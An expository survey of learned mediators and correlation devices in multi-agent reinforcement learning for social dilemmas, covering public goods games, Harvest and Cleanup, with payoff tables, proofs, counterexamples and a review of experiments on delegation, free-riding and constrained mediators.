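# Learned mediators and correlation devices in sequential social dilemmas: the experimental evidence

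## Sequential social dilemmas, mediators and correlation devices

A sequential social dilemma is a game over many time steps in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. Farmers who maintain a shared irrigation system face this kind of problem, as do crews who fish the same waters. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, build small video games with this structure and observe how self-interested learners behave. Game theory offers two kinds of outside help that leave the agents self-interested. A mediator is a third party that chooses actions only for the agents who agree to it. A correlation device sends signals or recommendations that agents may use when choosing their actions, but it cannot act for them.

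The usual formal model is the Markov game. At each time step, every agent observes the state of the environment, often only in part, and picks an action. The next state and each agent's separate reward depend on all the agents' actions and partly on chance. An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the game, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

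An independent learner improves its policy using only its own experience and reward. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) gave each agent its own neural network to keep learning independent. If all agents run on one shared network, any attempt by one to exploit the others changes the behaviour of all of them at once, so cooperation in the experiment may result from the shared network rather than from each agent's own interest.

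### Public goods, Harvest and Cleanup

In the public goods game each of N agents holds one unit and decides whether to contribute it. The rules multiply the total contribution by a number n, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and divide the result equally among all N agents, including those who gave nothing. With c_i equal to 1 if agent i contributes and 0 if it does not, its reward is

r_i = (n/N) × (total contributions) − c_i

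A contribution costs the giver 1 and returns n/N to the giver, which is less than 1. So contributing changes an agent's own reward by n/N − 1, a loss, and the loss is the same whatever the others do. Withholding is therefore the dominant strategy. Yet if everyone contributes, each agent earns n − 1, and if nobody does, each earns 0. The smallest version that Ivanov and colleagues use has N = 3 and n = 2, which gives a single agent these rewards:

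| | No other contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contributes | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Agent withholds | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent earns 1/3 more by withholding in every column, although all three agents prefer the 1 they get from full contribution to the 0 they get from none. The size of this temptation depends on both the number of agents and the multiplier n. With ten agents and n still at 2, an agent earns 0.8 more by withholding. A comparison between small and large groups in this game can therefore easily confuse the effect of group size with the effect of a sharper conflict of interest.

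The basic game consists of a single decision, whereas Harvest and Cleanup are long games on a two-dimensional grid. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) is the source of their standard rules. Five agents move around the grid. Each agent sees only a window of the grid around itself and receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

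In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If the agents strip a patch completely, nothing grows there again. Each agent does best in the short run by picking as fast as it can, but the group does best over the 1,000 steps of an episode if its members cooperate by leaving enough apples unpicked.

Agents cooperate in Cleanup by removing waste from a river. The waste builds up steadily and slows the growth of apples in an orchard elsewhere on the map. Above a certain level of waste, growth stops. Each episode begins just above that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent has to leave the orchard to reach the river. If others clean, an agent therefore earns most by staying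 in the orchard. The group does not need everyone at the river at once, however, so agents also have to work out who should clean and when, a problem that does not arise in the one-step public goods game.

Both games usually let agents fine one another by giving up some of their own reward. The amounts vary between versions. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), an agent loses 1 for firing and 50 for being hit, while in McKee and colleagues' Cleanup it loses 4 and 40. With fines alone, the ordinary selfish learners that Hughes and colleagues trained failed to reach good group outcomes in either game.

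### Schelling diagrams

One can see the dilemma in the public goods game from its formula, but not in a gridworld, because agents there have no move called "cooperate". They step, turn and fire beams. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that cooperation is a strategy that agents must learn and that may take a long sequence of these moves. Hughes and colleagues therefore define a dilemma relative to two sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting, and compare them in a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling.

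The horizontal axis of the diagram shows ℓ, the number of co-players who cooperate. The curve R_c(ℓ+1) gives the average return of a cooperator if one more agent joins those ℓ in cooperating, and R_d(ℓ) gives the average return of a defector if that agent defects. The two curves therefore show what the last agent would earn from each choice at every value of ℓ. The small table above presents a Schelling diagram in numerical form.

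A game is a dilemma if its curves show that agents get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and higher than a cooperator gets when defectors exploit it. Defection must also beat cooperation when few others cooperate, which Hughes and colleagues call fear, or when many do, which they call greed. The public goods game has both. The kind of help agents need depends on which is present. With fear alone, an agent that expects the others to cooperate has no reason to defect, so coordinating expectations may be enough. With greed, an agent has a reason to defect even when it expects the others to cooperate.

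Drawing the curves requires agents that reliably cooperate or defect, and Hughes and colleagues obtained them by altering the games. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and added a small group reward to encourage the rest to clean. They trained agents under these restrictions and plotted the returns, and both games met the conditions.

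A later test suite, *SocialJax* (2025), uses the same curves, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) applies them to agents that run on a language model, GPT-6-Luna. Its cooperators and defectors differ only in one item of the prompt, which asks defectors to look after themselves but does not forbid them to clean. The agents do not know each other's roles, and each keeps the same role through five trials of 400 steps. Both environments in *OpenSocialJax* again qualified as dilemmas.

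A Schelling diagram compares only the policies included in it. It shows that an agent choosing only between cooperation and defection has an incentive to defect, but not whether a third policy, such as cooperating only with cooperators, would resolve the dilemma.

### Mediators

The learning experiments build on the definition of a mediator that the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz gave in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Each agent may send the mediator a message or stay out, and those who send one form the coalition. For every possible coalition, the mediator has a joint policy, which may be random and may correlate the members' actions. It plays that policy on their behalf while everyone else plays for themselves. Ivanov and colleagues adopt the "minimal" version, in which the only possible message is consent to delegate, meaning to let the mediator choose one's action.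 Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a minimal mediator can implement any equilibrium that a mediator with richer messages can.

Such a mediator has no power over an agent that stays out. But an agent that accepts must do whatever the mediator's protocol prescribes, as Tennenholtz makes explicit in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*. The mediator has leverage because it has a separate policy for each coalition, so it can treat a full coalition differently from one that an agent has declined to join.

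The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. In the version that Ivanov and colleagues use, two agents who both cooperate get 2 each and two who both defect get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator −5. Defecting is dominant. Now add a mediator that cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The game acquires a third row and column (the row agent's payoff stands first):

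| | Defect | Cooperate | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| Delegate | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

If the other agent delegates, delegating yields 2, defecting yields 0 and cooperating without the mediator yields −5. If the other agent defects, delegating and defecting both yield 0, because the mediator defects when only one agent delegates. If the other agent cooperates without the mediator, delegating and defecting both yield 7. Delegating is therefore never worse than any alternative, and it is strictly better when the other agent also delegates. Mutual delegation is an equilibrium that gives each agent 2, compared with 0 in the equilibrium of the original game.

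Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. An agent gains nothing by delegating alone against a defector, so two agents that have both learned to defect have little reason to change. The table proves that voluntary cooperation is possible, but not that agents will learn to cooperate.

Monderer and Tennenholtz show more generally that in any symmetric game, where the agents are interchangeable, some mediator makes unanimous delegation an equilibrium and achieves the highest possible total reward. The public goods game is symmetric, so such a mediator exists for it. The theorem does not provide a way for a learning algorithm to find that mediator, and it does not extend to asymmetric games. Ivanov and colleagues address both problems by adding the agents' incentives to the mediator's training objective. In their experiments, they ask only whether a single agent would leave the equilibrium, which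 is less demanding than the original theory. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in equilibria that groups of agents cannot profitably leave together.

The mediator's information differs between experiments. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), each agent submits an ordinary action and chooses whether to delegate. The mediator receives all the submitted actions, including those of agents who refused, before it chooses actions for those who accepted. The mediator of Ivanov and colleagues receives information about who has joined and what the members observe, but not about what the outsiders are about to do. The Pareto mediator therefore has a considerable information advantage, which matters when comparing the results.

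### Correlation devices

A correlation device sends signals to agents but does not act for them. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues describe the classical form, which they call a correlator, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*. It draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution that every agent knows, then sends each agent its own suggested action, which the agent is free to ignore. If no agent gains by departing from its suggested action, a condition called obedience, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. A device may also send a signal that recommends no action, such as a random number visible to all, and leave the agents to learn how to use it.

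Davis and colleagues note that a mediator can bring about an equivalent of every correlated equilibrium. The reverse does not hold, because in the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent advised to cooperate always earns more by defecting. However, McAleer and colleagues observe that recommendations apply much more widely, since a third party can often give advice but cannot take over anyone's actions.

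McKee and colleagues had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. When players could tell each other apart, they cleaned more and relied more on taking turns at the river, and the groups that took turns more tended to earn more. Nobody told these players whose turn it was. A shared signal could plausibly be used to assign turns to learning agents, though an agent could still stay in the orchard when its turn came.

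### Measuring voluntary cooperation

Experimenters often measure cooperation by the agents' total reward. Jaques and colleagues use this measure too, but found two cases in which it was misleading. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples. The total was still very high, because four harvesters deplete the apples less than five do, and the researchers had to discard those runs. In Cleanup, they trained agents to maximise the reward of the whole group. Across all the settings they tried, every solution with a total above 20 left at least one agent with a return of zero or below.

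Weighting the total by how equally the agents share it, as Jaques and colleagues also do, corrects for such lopsided results, but it doesn't show whether each agent would choose to cooperate in its own interest. Two agents programmed to maximise their joint reward would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and collect 2 each, but a selfish newcomer paired with either of them would take 7 and leave its partner with −5. Ivanov and colleagues object to total reward for this reason. In their view, agents with separate interests cooperate only if none of them could earn more by acting differently.

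Three measures together come closer to capturing this. The opt-in rate is the share of occasions on which agents delegate when they are free to refuse. Ivanov and colleagues propose it as a general measure of cooperation, and McAleer and colleagues report it too. Taken alone, it can make a mediator look more effective than it is. Against a defector in the table above, delegating and defecting give the same payoff, so an agent might delegate constantly without any cooperation.

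Measuring reward relative to full cooperation guards against that. On this scale, 0 is universal selfishness and 1 is universal cooperation. In the public goods game with N = 3 and n = 2, two contributors and one free-rider earn a total of 2 out of a possible 3, or 0.67. Harvest and Cleanup have no formula for the top of the scale, so researchers have to use the best result that a trained group has reached instead.

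The gain from deviating is the amount an agent could add to its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. It is zero or less in any equilibrium, and it is 1/3 under full contribution in the three-agent public goods game without a mediator. One can calculate it exactly in a matrix game, but in a gridworld one has to train a new agent to exploit the others, which gives only a lower bound because training might miss a better exploiter. If there is a mediator, its policies stay fixed but its actions may change, because an agent that withdraws faces whatever the mediator does for the smaller remaining coalition.

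## Delegating a whole episode in two-player Cleanup

McAleer and colleagues tested mediators in Cleanup by letting two learning agents choose, at the start of each episode, whether to play for themselves or have the mediator play for them until the end. They compared a Pareto mediator, which is meant to improve the results of the agents that delegate, with a punishing mediator, which uses those agents to harm any agent that doesn't. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, but never learned to delegate to the punishing one.

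### The Pareto and punishing mediators

In a one-step game with either mediator, let D be the set of agents that delegate, a_D the actions they submitted, and a_O the actions of the outsiders, meaning the agents that refused. The Pareto mediator replaces a_D with the combination of actions b that solves this problem:

maximise Σ u_i(b, a_O), summed over the agents i in D

subject to u_i(b, a_O) ≥ u_i(a_D, a_O) for every agent i in D

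Here u_i is agent i's payoff. The mediator maximizes the delegators' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than they would be under the submitted actions. It takes the outsiders' actions as fixed and ignores their payoffs. A solution always exists because the mediator can keep the submitted actions.

The punishing mediator maximises the total payoff if everyone delegates. If anyone refuses, it switches to a different problem:

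minimise Σ u_j(b, a_O), summed over the agents j outside D

No constraint protects the delegators in this second problem, so they bear whatever the punishment costs.

McAleer and colleagues illustrate the Pareto mediator with a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents receive 2 each if both submit "defect" and delegate. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier give the same result. The table below assumes that a lone delegator plays the action it submitted, as McAleer and colleagues do in Cleanup.

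| | Defect | Cooperate | Defect and delegate | Cooperate and delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 | 7, −5 |
| Cooperate | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 | 2, 2 |
| Defect and delegate | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | **2, 2** | 7, −5 |
| Cooperate and delegate | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 | 2, 2 |

The mediator changes only the cell in bold. Each delegating agent submits an action as its fallback. If both submit "defect", they would get 0 each without the mediator, which can move them to mutual cooperation because both gain. If one submits "defect" and the other "cooperate", the mediator can't help the cooperator, because any change would take the defector below 7. An agent therefore does best to delegate and submit "defect", whatever the other does.

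A punishing mediator would be equally attractive in this game. Defection harms an outsider most and is also the best action for the lone delegator, so the delegator loses no reward by punishing. The two mediators differ in appeal only in games where an agent has to give up some of its own reward to harm another, as in Cleanup.

### Why delegation is safe with two agents

McAleer and colleagues explain the agents' behaviour in Cleanup by weak dominance. Delegating to the Pareto mediator is never worse than refusing, whatever the other agents do, and is sometimes better. Under the rule in the table, the proof takes two steps. Suppose an agent has settled on an action x and the other agent has submitted y.

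If the other agent refuses to delegate, both agents' actions stand whatever the first agent chooses, so delegating makes no difference. If the other agent delegates, the first agent gets u(x, y) by refusing, because the mediator does not change a lone delegator's action, and at least u(x, y) by delegating, because of the mediator's constraint. Delegating is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever the mediator improves the first agent's payoff.

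The second step fails if the mediator also improves the action of a lone delegator, as the optimisation problem would allow. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

The column agent submits Left and delegates. If the row agent plays Top without delegating, the mediator switches the column agent to Right, which raises the column agent's payoff from 0 to 1 and happens to give the row agent 3. If the row agent submits Top and delegates, the mediator chooses Bottom and Left because that outcome has the highest total payoff, and the row agent gets only 1. The row agent would have done better by not delegating and benefiting from the mediator's choice for the column agent.

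In a further proposition, McAleer and colleagues argue that in a two-player game, any pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) in which both agents delegate to the Pareto mediator has at least as high a total payoff as any pure equilibrium of the original game. This is easy to show if the mediator gives a lone delegator its best reply and best replies are unique. Either agent can then stop delegating and play its part of an original equilibrium, and the mediator will play the other part for the agent that still delegates. Each agent can therefore secure its original equilibrium payoff, so it must get at least that much in any equilibrium where both delegate.

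Under the simpler rule that they use in Cleanup, the proposition can fail:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 20, 0 |

Without a mediator, it is an equilibrium for both agents to play B, with a total of 10. With the mediator, it is an equilibrium for both to submit A and delegate, with a total of 7. The column agent earns 1 in this second equilibrium, but it can't gain by switching to B. If it submits B and delegates, the submitted pair would give both agents 0, and the mediator instead chooses the outcome with the largest total, which gives the row agent 20 and the column agent 0. If it plays B without delegating, the row agent still plays A and the column agent again gets 0. McAleer and colleagues' proof assumes that a mediator able to move both agents to the original equilibrium will leave each at least as well off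 as in that equilibrium, but a mediator that maximises the total may not.

So the rule for lone delegators matters even with two agents. Leaving their actions unchanged makes delegation safe but does not guarantee a good equilibrium, while improving their actions guarantees a good equilibrium but does not make delegation safe.

### A third agent

With three agents, delegating to the Pareto mediator is no longer always weakly dominant under either rule. Suppose all three submit "withhold" in a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. The mediator will not contribute for a lone delegator, who would lose 1/3. It will contribute for two delegators, because each gains 1/3, and for three, because each gains 1.

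| Number delegating | Payoff of each delegator | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

If two agents delegate, the third gets 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining. Neither of the two gains by leaving, which would reduce its payoff from 1/3 to 0. The equilibrium is therefore a coalition of two and one free-rider, who together earn two-thirds of the total under full cooperation. Ivanov and colleagues derive the same payoffs for a mediator that maximises its coalition's total.

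The Pareto mediator meets its constraint in every row of this table. The constraint compares a delegator's payoff with what the submitted actions would have produced, whereas an agent deciding whether to delegate compares that payoff with what it would get by not delegating. The two comparisons are the same under the two-agent Cleanup rule because the mediator does nothing when either agent refuses. They differ when the mediator can still raise payoffs for a coalition that an agent has declined to join.

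The punishing mediator would do better here. If the third agent refused to delegate, the mediator would withhold on behalf of the other two, and the third agent would get 0 instead of the 1 it could get by joining. All three would then have reason to delegate. If the mediator carried out the threat, the other two would each lose the 1/3 they could have earned, but in equilibrium it would never have to.

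McAleer and colleagues also compared mediators in one-step games with randomly drawn payoffs, where the Pareto mediator greatly increased total payoff. If everyone delegates, a mediator has much more room for such improvement when agents have more actions, because there are more possible outcomes. Suppose every payoff is an independent random draw. With two agents and two actions each, there is about a 48% chance that a randomly chosen outcome could be replaced by one that is better for both. With ten actions each, the chance is about 95%. With three agents, the chances of finding an outcome better for all three are about 44% and 97%. These percentages don't account for the extra opportunities to free-ride that come with more agents.

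### The Cleanup experiment

This experiment used a version of Cleanup with two agents. They saw the grid from above, could move in four directions, and had to be near an object to interact with it. Each could also fire the game's usual penalty beam at the other.

Cleanup usually has more than two agents, but two are enough to create a dilemma. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) uses a seven-by-seven Cleanup map where one agent starts at the river and the other near the apples. The two places are so far apart that the game ends early unless the agents divide the work. Without an additional incentive, cooperation was not attractive to either agent.

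McAleer and colleagues trained both agents as independent learners with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy in small steps towards actions that brought more reward than expected. The networks were small, each with one image-processing layer, two layers of 32 units and a memory layer of 256 units. The experiments ran on a single graphics card.

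At the first time step, an agent could delegate all its remaining actions in the episode. What happened next depended on the mediator and on the other agent's choice:

| | Both delegate | One delegates | Neither delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto mediator | Cooperative policy plays for both | Both agents play their own policies | Both agents play their own policies |
| Punishing mediator | Cooperative policy plays for both | Punishing policy plays for the delegator | Both agents play their own policies |

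The researchers trained the cooperative and punishing policies before the experiment and did not change them during it. For the cooperative policy, they trained two agents separately but gave both the same goal, to maximize the sum of their rewards. For the punishing policy, each agent's goal was to minimize the other's reward.

This is much simpler than the one-step definition, in which the Pareto mediator receives the submitted actions and calculates what each delegator would have earned. In Cleanup, the mediator plays one fixed policy that maximises total reward, and its design does not ensure that both agents gain.

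McAleer and colleagues tracked the average and minimum reward of the two agents over windows of 100 episodes. With the Pareto mediator, both measures were much higher than without a mediator, and the agents came to delegate 100% of the time. The higher minimum suggests that the gains did not all go to one agent. With the punishing mediator, the average was similar to the average without a mediator, but the minimum was much lower. Both mediators offered the same cooperative policy when both agents delegated, so the difference in how often agents delegated must come from what happened when only one agent delegated.

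The 100% opt-in rate is strong evidence that independent learners can find a cooperative arrangement that they are free to refuse at the start of every episode, but weaker evidence that the mediator overcame a conflict of interest. The mediator was already trained, while the agents began with no skill at the game, so they would have had reason to delegate even without a dilemma. If both agents delegate from early in training, they also get little practice at playing for themselves, so the alternative to delegating may remain poor. Offering the mediator to agents that had already learned to play selfishly would show whether agents delegate to resolve the conflict of interest or because the mediator is more skilled.

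### Why the agents refused the punishing mediator

In theory, with a punishing mediator, mutual delegation and mutual refusal are both equilibria. If one agent is certain to delegate, the other should delegate too, because it would then get the rewards of cooperation instead of facing an opponent dedicated to harming it. But an agent that delegates alone becomes a punisher and gives up reward, so neither has reason to delegate if the other refuses. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they behave while learning.

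Let p be the probability that the other agent delegates. Write C for an agent's reward when both delegate, S for its reward when neither does, L for the reward of a lone delegator and P for the reward of an agent that refuses and gets punished. Delegating pays if

p × C + (1 − p) × L > p × P + (1 − p) × S

which is the same as

p > (S − L) / [(S − L) + (C − P)]

With the Pareto mediator, L and P both equal S, because a single refusal restores the original game. The threshold is then zero, and any chance that the other agent will delegate is enough. With the punishing mediator, L is lower than S and the threshold is positive. Some invented rewards show how much this can matter:

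| | Other agent delegates | Other agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate to the Pareto mediator | 10 | 4 |
| Refuse the Pareto mediator | 4 | 4 |
| Delegate to the punishing mediator | 10 | −4 |
| Refuse the punishing mediator | −6 | 4 |

The threshold for the punishing mediator is 8/24, or one-third. Suppose that two inexperienced agents each delegate 20% of the time. With the Pareto mediator, an agent expects 5.2 from delegating and 4 from refusing, so it will learn to delegate more often, which makes delegating more attractive to the other agent. With the punishing mediator, it expects −1.2 from delegating and 2 from refusing, so it will learn to delegate less often, which gives the other agent even less reason to delegate.

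McAleer and colleagues describe the same process in Cleanup. When one agent delegated to the punishing mediator, the other usually had not, and both earned little because one was punishing the other. McAleer and colleagues connect such outcomes with risk dominance, a game-theoretic criterion that favours the equilibrium whose payoffs depend less on unpredictable behaviour by others. The low minimum reward also fits this account, since a few episodes of punishment can make the minimum very low but barely change an average over 100 episodes.

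A harsher punishment should make delegation more attractive, because it lowers P and with it the threshold. The beam in Cleanup is harsh, and firing it seems to carry only a small penalty. According to *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the open-source version of the game, which McAleer and colleagues also cite, has the same penalties as Jaques and colleagues' version, 1 for firing and 50 for being hit. If the experiment kept these values, the firing penalty alone can hardly explain why the agents refused to delegate. A more likely explanation is that punishing lowered the punisher's own reward in other ways. The punishing policy gave that reward no weight, so it had no incentive to collect apples or to avoid being hit by an opponent that also had a beam.

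The experiment therefore shows only that this punishing policy fails with agents that start from scratch. A policy that weighed the harm to the refuser against the punisher's own loss would have a lower threshold, and agents that began by delegating most of the time might have kept doing so. McAleer and colleagues did not test either change in Cleanup. They criticize punishing mediators more broadly for producing low total reward whenever the agents are not at the intended equilibrium, and learning agents spend much of their time away from it.

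### Larger groups and later gridworld tests

With two agents, the mediator acts for one or both of them, so neither can stay out of a cooperating coalition and benefit from it. According to Ivanov and colleagues, this is why free-riding on a coalition first appears with three agents. Cleanup normally has more than two agents. Hughes and colleagues used five, and the example code in *SocialJax* creates a game with seven.

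Free-riding is easy to find in games of that size. In *OpenSocialJax*, language-model agents played a five-agent variant of Cleanup and wrote notes to themselves after each trial. In one run, a GPT-6-Luna agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. Another agent in the same trial had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten no apples. A GPT-6-Sol agent noted that its harvest had risen from 12 apples to 44 when it left the cleaning to others.

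A Pareto mediator for five agents would need a rule for what to do when only some of them, say three, delegate. If it sends some of the three to clean because the coalition gains overall, the two outsiders can stay in the orchard and collect the extra apples, like the third agent in the public goods game. If it does nothing until all five agree, as in the two-agent experiment, one refusal prevents cooperation. The 100% opt-in rate with two agents doesn't show how either policy would perform.

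The agents also could not change their decision after the first step. An agent that the mediator sends to the river might prefer to take back control once the apples have started to grow, but in this experiment delegating only had to be worthwhile over the whole episode. McAleer and colleagues suggest letting agents delegate during the game as future work, since this would give them more autonomy and let them respond to new information. Shorter commitments would make the mediator's task harder, because it would have to make staying worthwhile at every point where an agent could leave.

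The mediator was also fixed, so it could not learn to offer a different division of the work when agents refused. Ivanov and colleagues later trained a mediator together with the agents, but in matrix games and public goods games, and left larger environments to future work.

No later study appears to have tested a mediator in Cleanup. Researchers have continued to use the game to test other remedies, including trading reward shares and the contracts in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). *CoopEval* (2026) lets language-model agents delegate to mediators, but in games where an agent picks one action from a short list.

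The closest later gridworld experiment is in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025). Its mediator chooses which agent leads, and the leader decides which resource the group collects next. The mediator never takes over an agent's actions. In the two-agent version, one resource gives the leader 5 and the follower 1, while another gives both 4. The mediator learns to get leaders to choose the fair resource by taking the agents' past rewards into account when it picks the next leader. It can also transfer reward between agents at the end of an episode, when the prospect of leading again no longer has any effect.

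Dodwadmath and Maghsudi judged the results by the reward of the worst-off agent, averaged over five runs. In the easier of their two settings, where it was enough to avoid choosing the wrong leader, simplified mediators without the full set of incentives worked well with two agents. With four agents, they performed poorly and their results varied widely between runs, while the full mediator remained stable. This gives some evidence that a mediator's success with two agents may not extend to larger groups. The experiment has no opt-in rate because the mediator chooses the leader for everyone and the agents cannot refuse.

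## Free-riding on a coalition in public goods games

With three or more agents, one can stay out of the coalition and profit from the cooperation of the rest. Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators to prevent this in public goods games of 3, 10 and 25 agents. The mediator learned from scratch alongside the agents. When it was trained only to maximise the coalition's total reward, one agent in the three-agent game learned to free-ride, and cooperation almost disappeared in the larger groups. When its training also took the agents' incentives into account, more than 90% of agents delegated to it at every group size, and the groups earned more than 80% of the reward from full cooperation.

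### How the mediator learns

Each agent has one more action than in the original game, which is to delegate. In a one-step game, play and training go as follows:

1. Every agent chooses between the original actions and delegating, without knowing what the others choose.
2. The agents that delegate form the coalition. The mediator's actor, a neural network that serves as its policy, receives the list of members together with one member's identity and observation. It returns a probability for each action that member could take. The mediator repeats this for every member.
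3. The game pays each agent its reward.
4. Each agent adjusts its own policy using only its own experience.
5. The mediator's critic, a second network, improves its predictions of every agent's reward, both inside and outside the coalition. The actor then raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than the critic had predicted.

The mediator chooses each member's action separately because the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the size of the coalition. With two actions and 25 members, there are more than 33 million combinations, but the mediator needs only 25 probabilities. Ivanov and colleagues simplified this further in the public goods game, where all members are interchangeable. Both of the mediator's networks receive only the size of the coalition, and the actor returns a single probability of contributing for every member. The agents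 still have separate networks.

The critic can estimate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have all delegated. The critic predicts agent 3's reward in this coalition, and it can also predict agent 3's reward as an outsider in the same situation if the coalition contained only agents 1 and 2. The critic needs every agent's observations and rewards, but only during training.

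These predictions depend on experience with both cases. When agents nearly always delegate, cooperation seems secure, but the critic has few recent examples of what a refuser earns, so its estimate of the gain from leaving may become unreliable.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi later built their leader-choosing mediator on the same idea of a third party that learns alongside the agents.

### The two constraints

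A naive mediator maximises the total reward of whichever coalition forms, regardless of whether its policy gives agents an incentive to join. Ivanov and colleagues therefore define a constrained mediator, which must also meet two conditions. Let V_i(C) be agent i's expected reward when the coalition is C.

The incentive-compatibility constraint applies to agents inside the coalition. Each must do at least as well as it would outside:

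average of V_i(C) ≥ average of V_i(C without i), over the coalitions that include i

The encouragement constraint applies to agents outside. None may do better than it would inside:

average of V_i(C with i) ≥ average of V_i(C), over the coalitions that exclude i

Both conditions use averages because an agent has to decide before it knows who else will join. An agent may therefore do worse in some coalitions than it would have outside them, as long as joining is worthwhile on average. A mediator can always meet both conditions by playing what its members would have played without it. As Ivanov and colleagues put it in the conference version, if agents prefer to deviate, the mediator can deviate for them. Meeting the conditions while also raising total reward is harder.

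In a one-step game where agents choose independently, both constraints compare agent i's average payoff from joining with its average payoff from staying out. When staying out gives the higher average, the incentive-compatibility constraint makes the mediator treat agent i better if i has joined, while the encouragement constraint makes the mediator cooperate less if i has not joined.

Ivanov and colleagues build the constraints into training with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights that grow while a constraint is violated and shrink when there is room to spare. Each agent i has a weight λ_i for the first constraint and a weight μ_i for the second. When the mediator learns which action to take for member i of coalition C, it maximises this mixture of rewards:

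(sum of r_j for all j in C) + λ_i × r_i − (sum of μ_j × r_j for all j outside C)

The first term is the naive mediator's goal. The second gives extra weight to the member whose action the mediator is choosing, and the third subtracts the rewards of outsiders. After each round of training, the weights change according to the critic's estimates:

log λ_i decreases by α × [V_i(C) − V_i(C without i)]

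log μ_i decreases by α × [V_i(C with i) − V_i(C)]

Here α is a small step size, 0.001 in the public goods game. If an agent does better outside, the bracket is negative and the weight increases. With a temptation of 1/3, a weight takes about 2,100 of the experiment's 20,000 updates to double. Using logarithms keeps the weights positive. In principle the weights could depend on what an agent observes, but Ivanov and colleagues used one number per agent for each constraint.

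Ivanov and colleagues argue that subtracting the outsiders' rewards does not make this a punishing mediator, because an incomplete coalition merely cooperates less often. It also differs in practice from the punishing mediator in Cleanup, which ignored its members' losses entirely. Here the members' rewards stay in the sum, and the weight on an outsider's reward stops growing once the outsider no longer benefits from refusing to join.

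### Two agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive mediator should be enough, because maximising each coalition's reward leads to the policy described earlier, which makes delegating weakly dominant. Ivanov and colleagues state that the encouragement constraint holds automatically in every two-agent game, but the game with the actions Top and Bottom discussed earlier is a counterexample, because the best action for a lone delegator also rewards the agent that refused to delegate.

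The prisoner's dilemma experiment turned out as expected. Without a mediator, both agents cooperated less than 1% of the time, averaged over 50 training runs. With the naive mediator, they delegated to it 96% and 97% of the time. The mediator cooperated with probability 0.98 for each agent when both had delegated and about 0.01 when only one had.

This result removes a doubt about the Cleanup experiment, where the agents may have delegated because the mediator already knew how to play. Here the mediator had no prior training, and with a single choice between two actions, it had little chance to play more skillfully than the agents. They delegated because delegating resolved their conflict of interest.

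### Three agents

In the public goods game with N = 3 and n = 2, a naive mediator learns to contribute for any coalition of two or three. Two agents then form a coalition and earn 1/3 each, while the third stays out and earns 4/3 instead of the 1 it would earn by joining. Economists had already found that such partial arrangements can be stable. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, proved that players may set up an institution that governs only some of them.

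The constrained mediator can remove the temptation by contributing less reliably for a coalition of two. Suppose it contributes for each member with probability p. An outsider then expects

(2/3) × 2p = 4p/3

which equals the 1 it would get by joining when p = 0.75. At any higher probability, the third agent gains by refusing. At any lower one, the two members give up reward without any need. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the best policy is to withhold for a single delegator, to contribute with probability 0.75 for two and always to contribute for three.

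The threat lowers each of the two members' expected payoff by only 1/12, from 1/3 to 1/4, while the outsider loses 1/3. A mediator that withheld completely would also deter free-riding, but its two members would then earn nothing, so agents still learning to cooperate would have no reward for forming a coalition of two.

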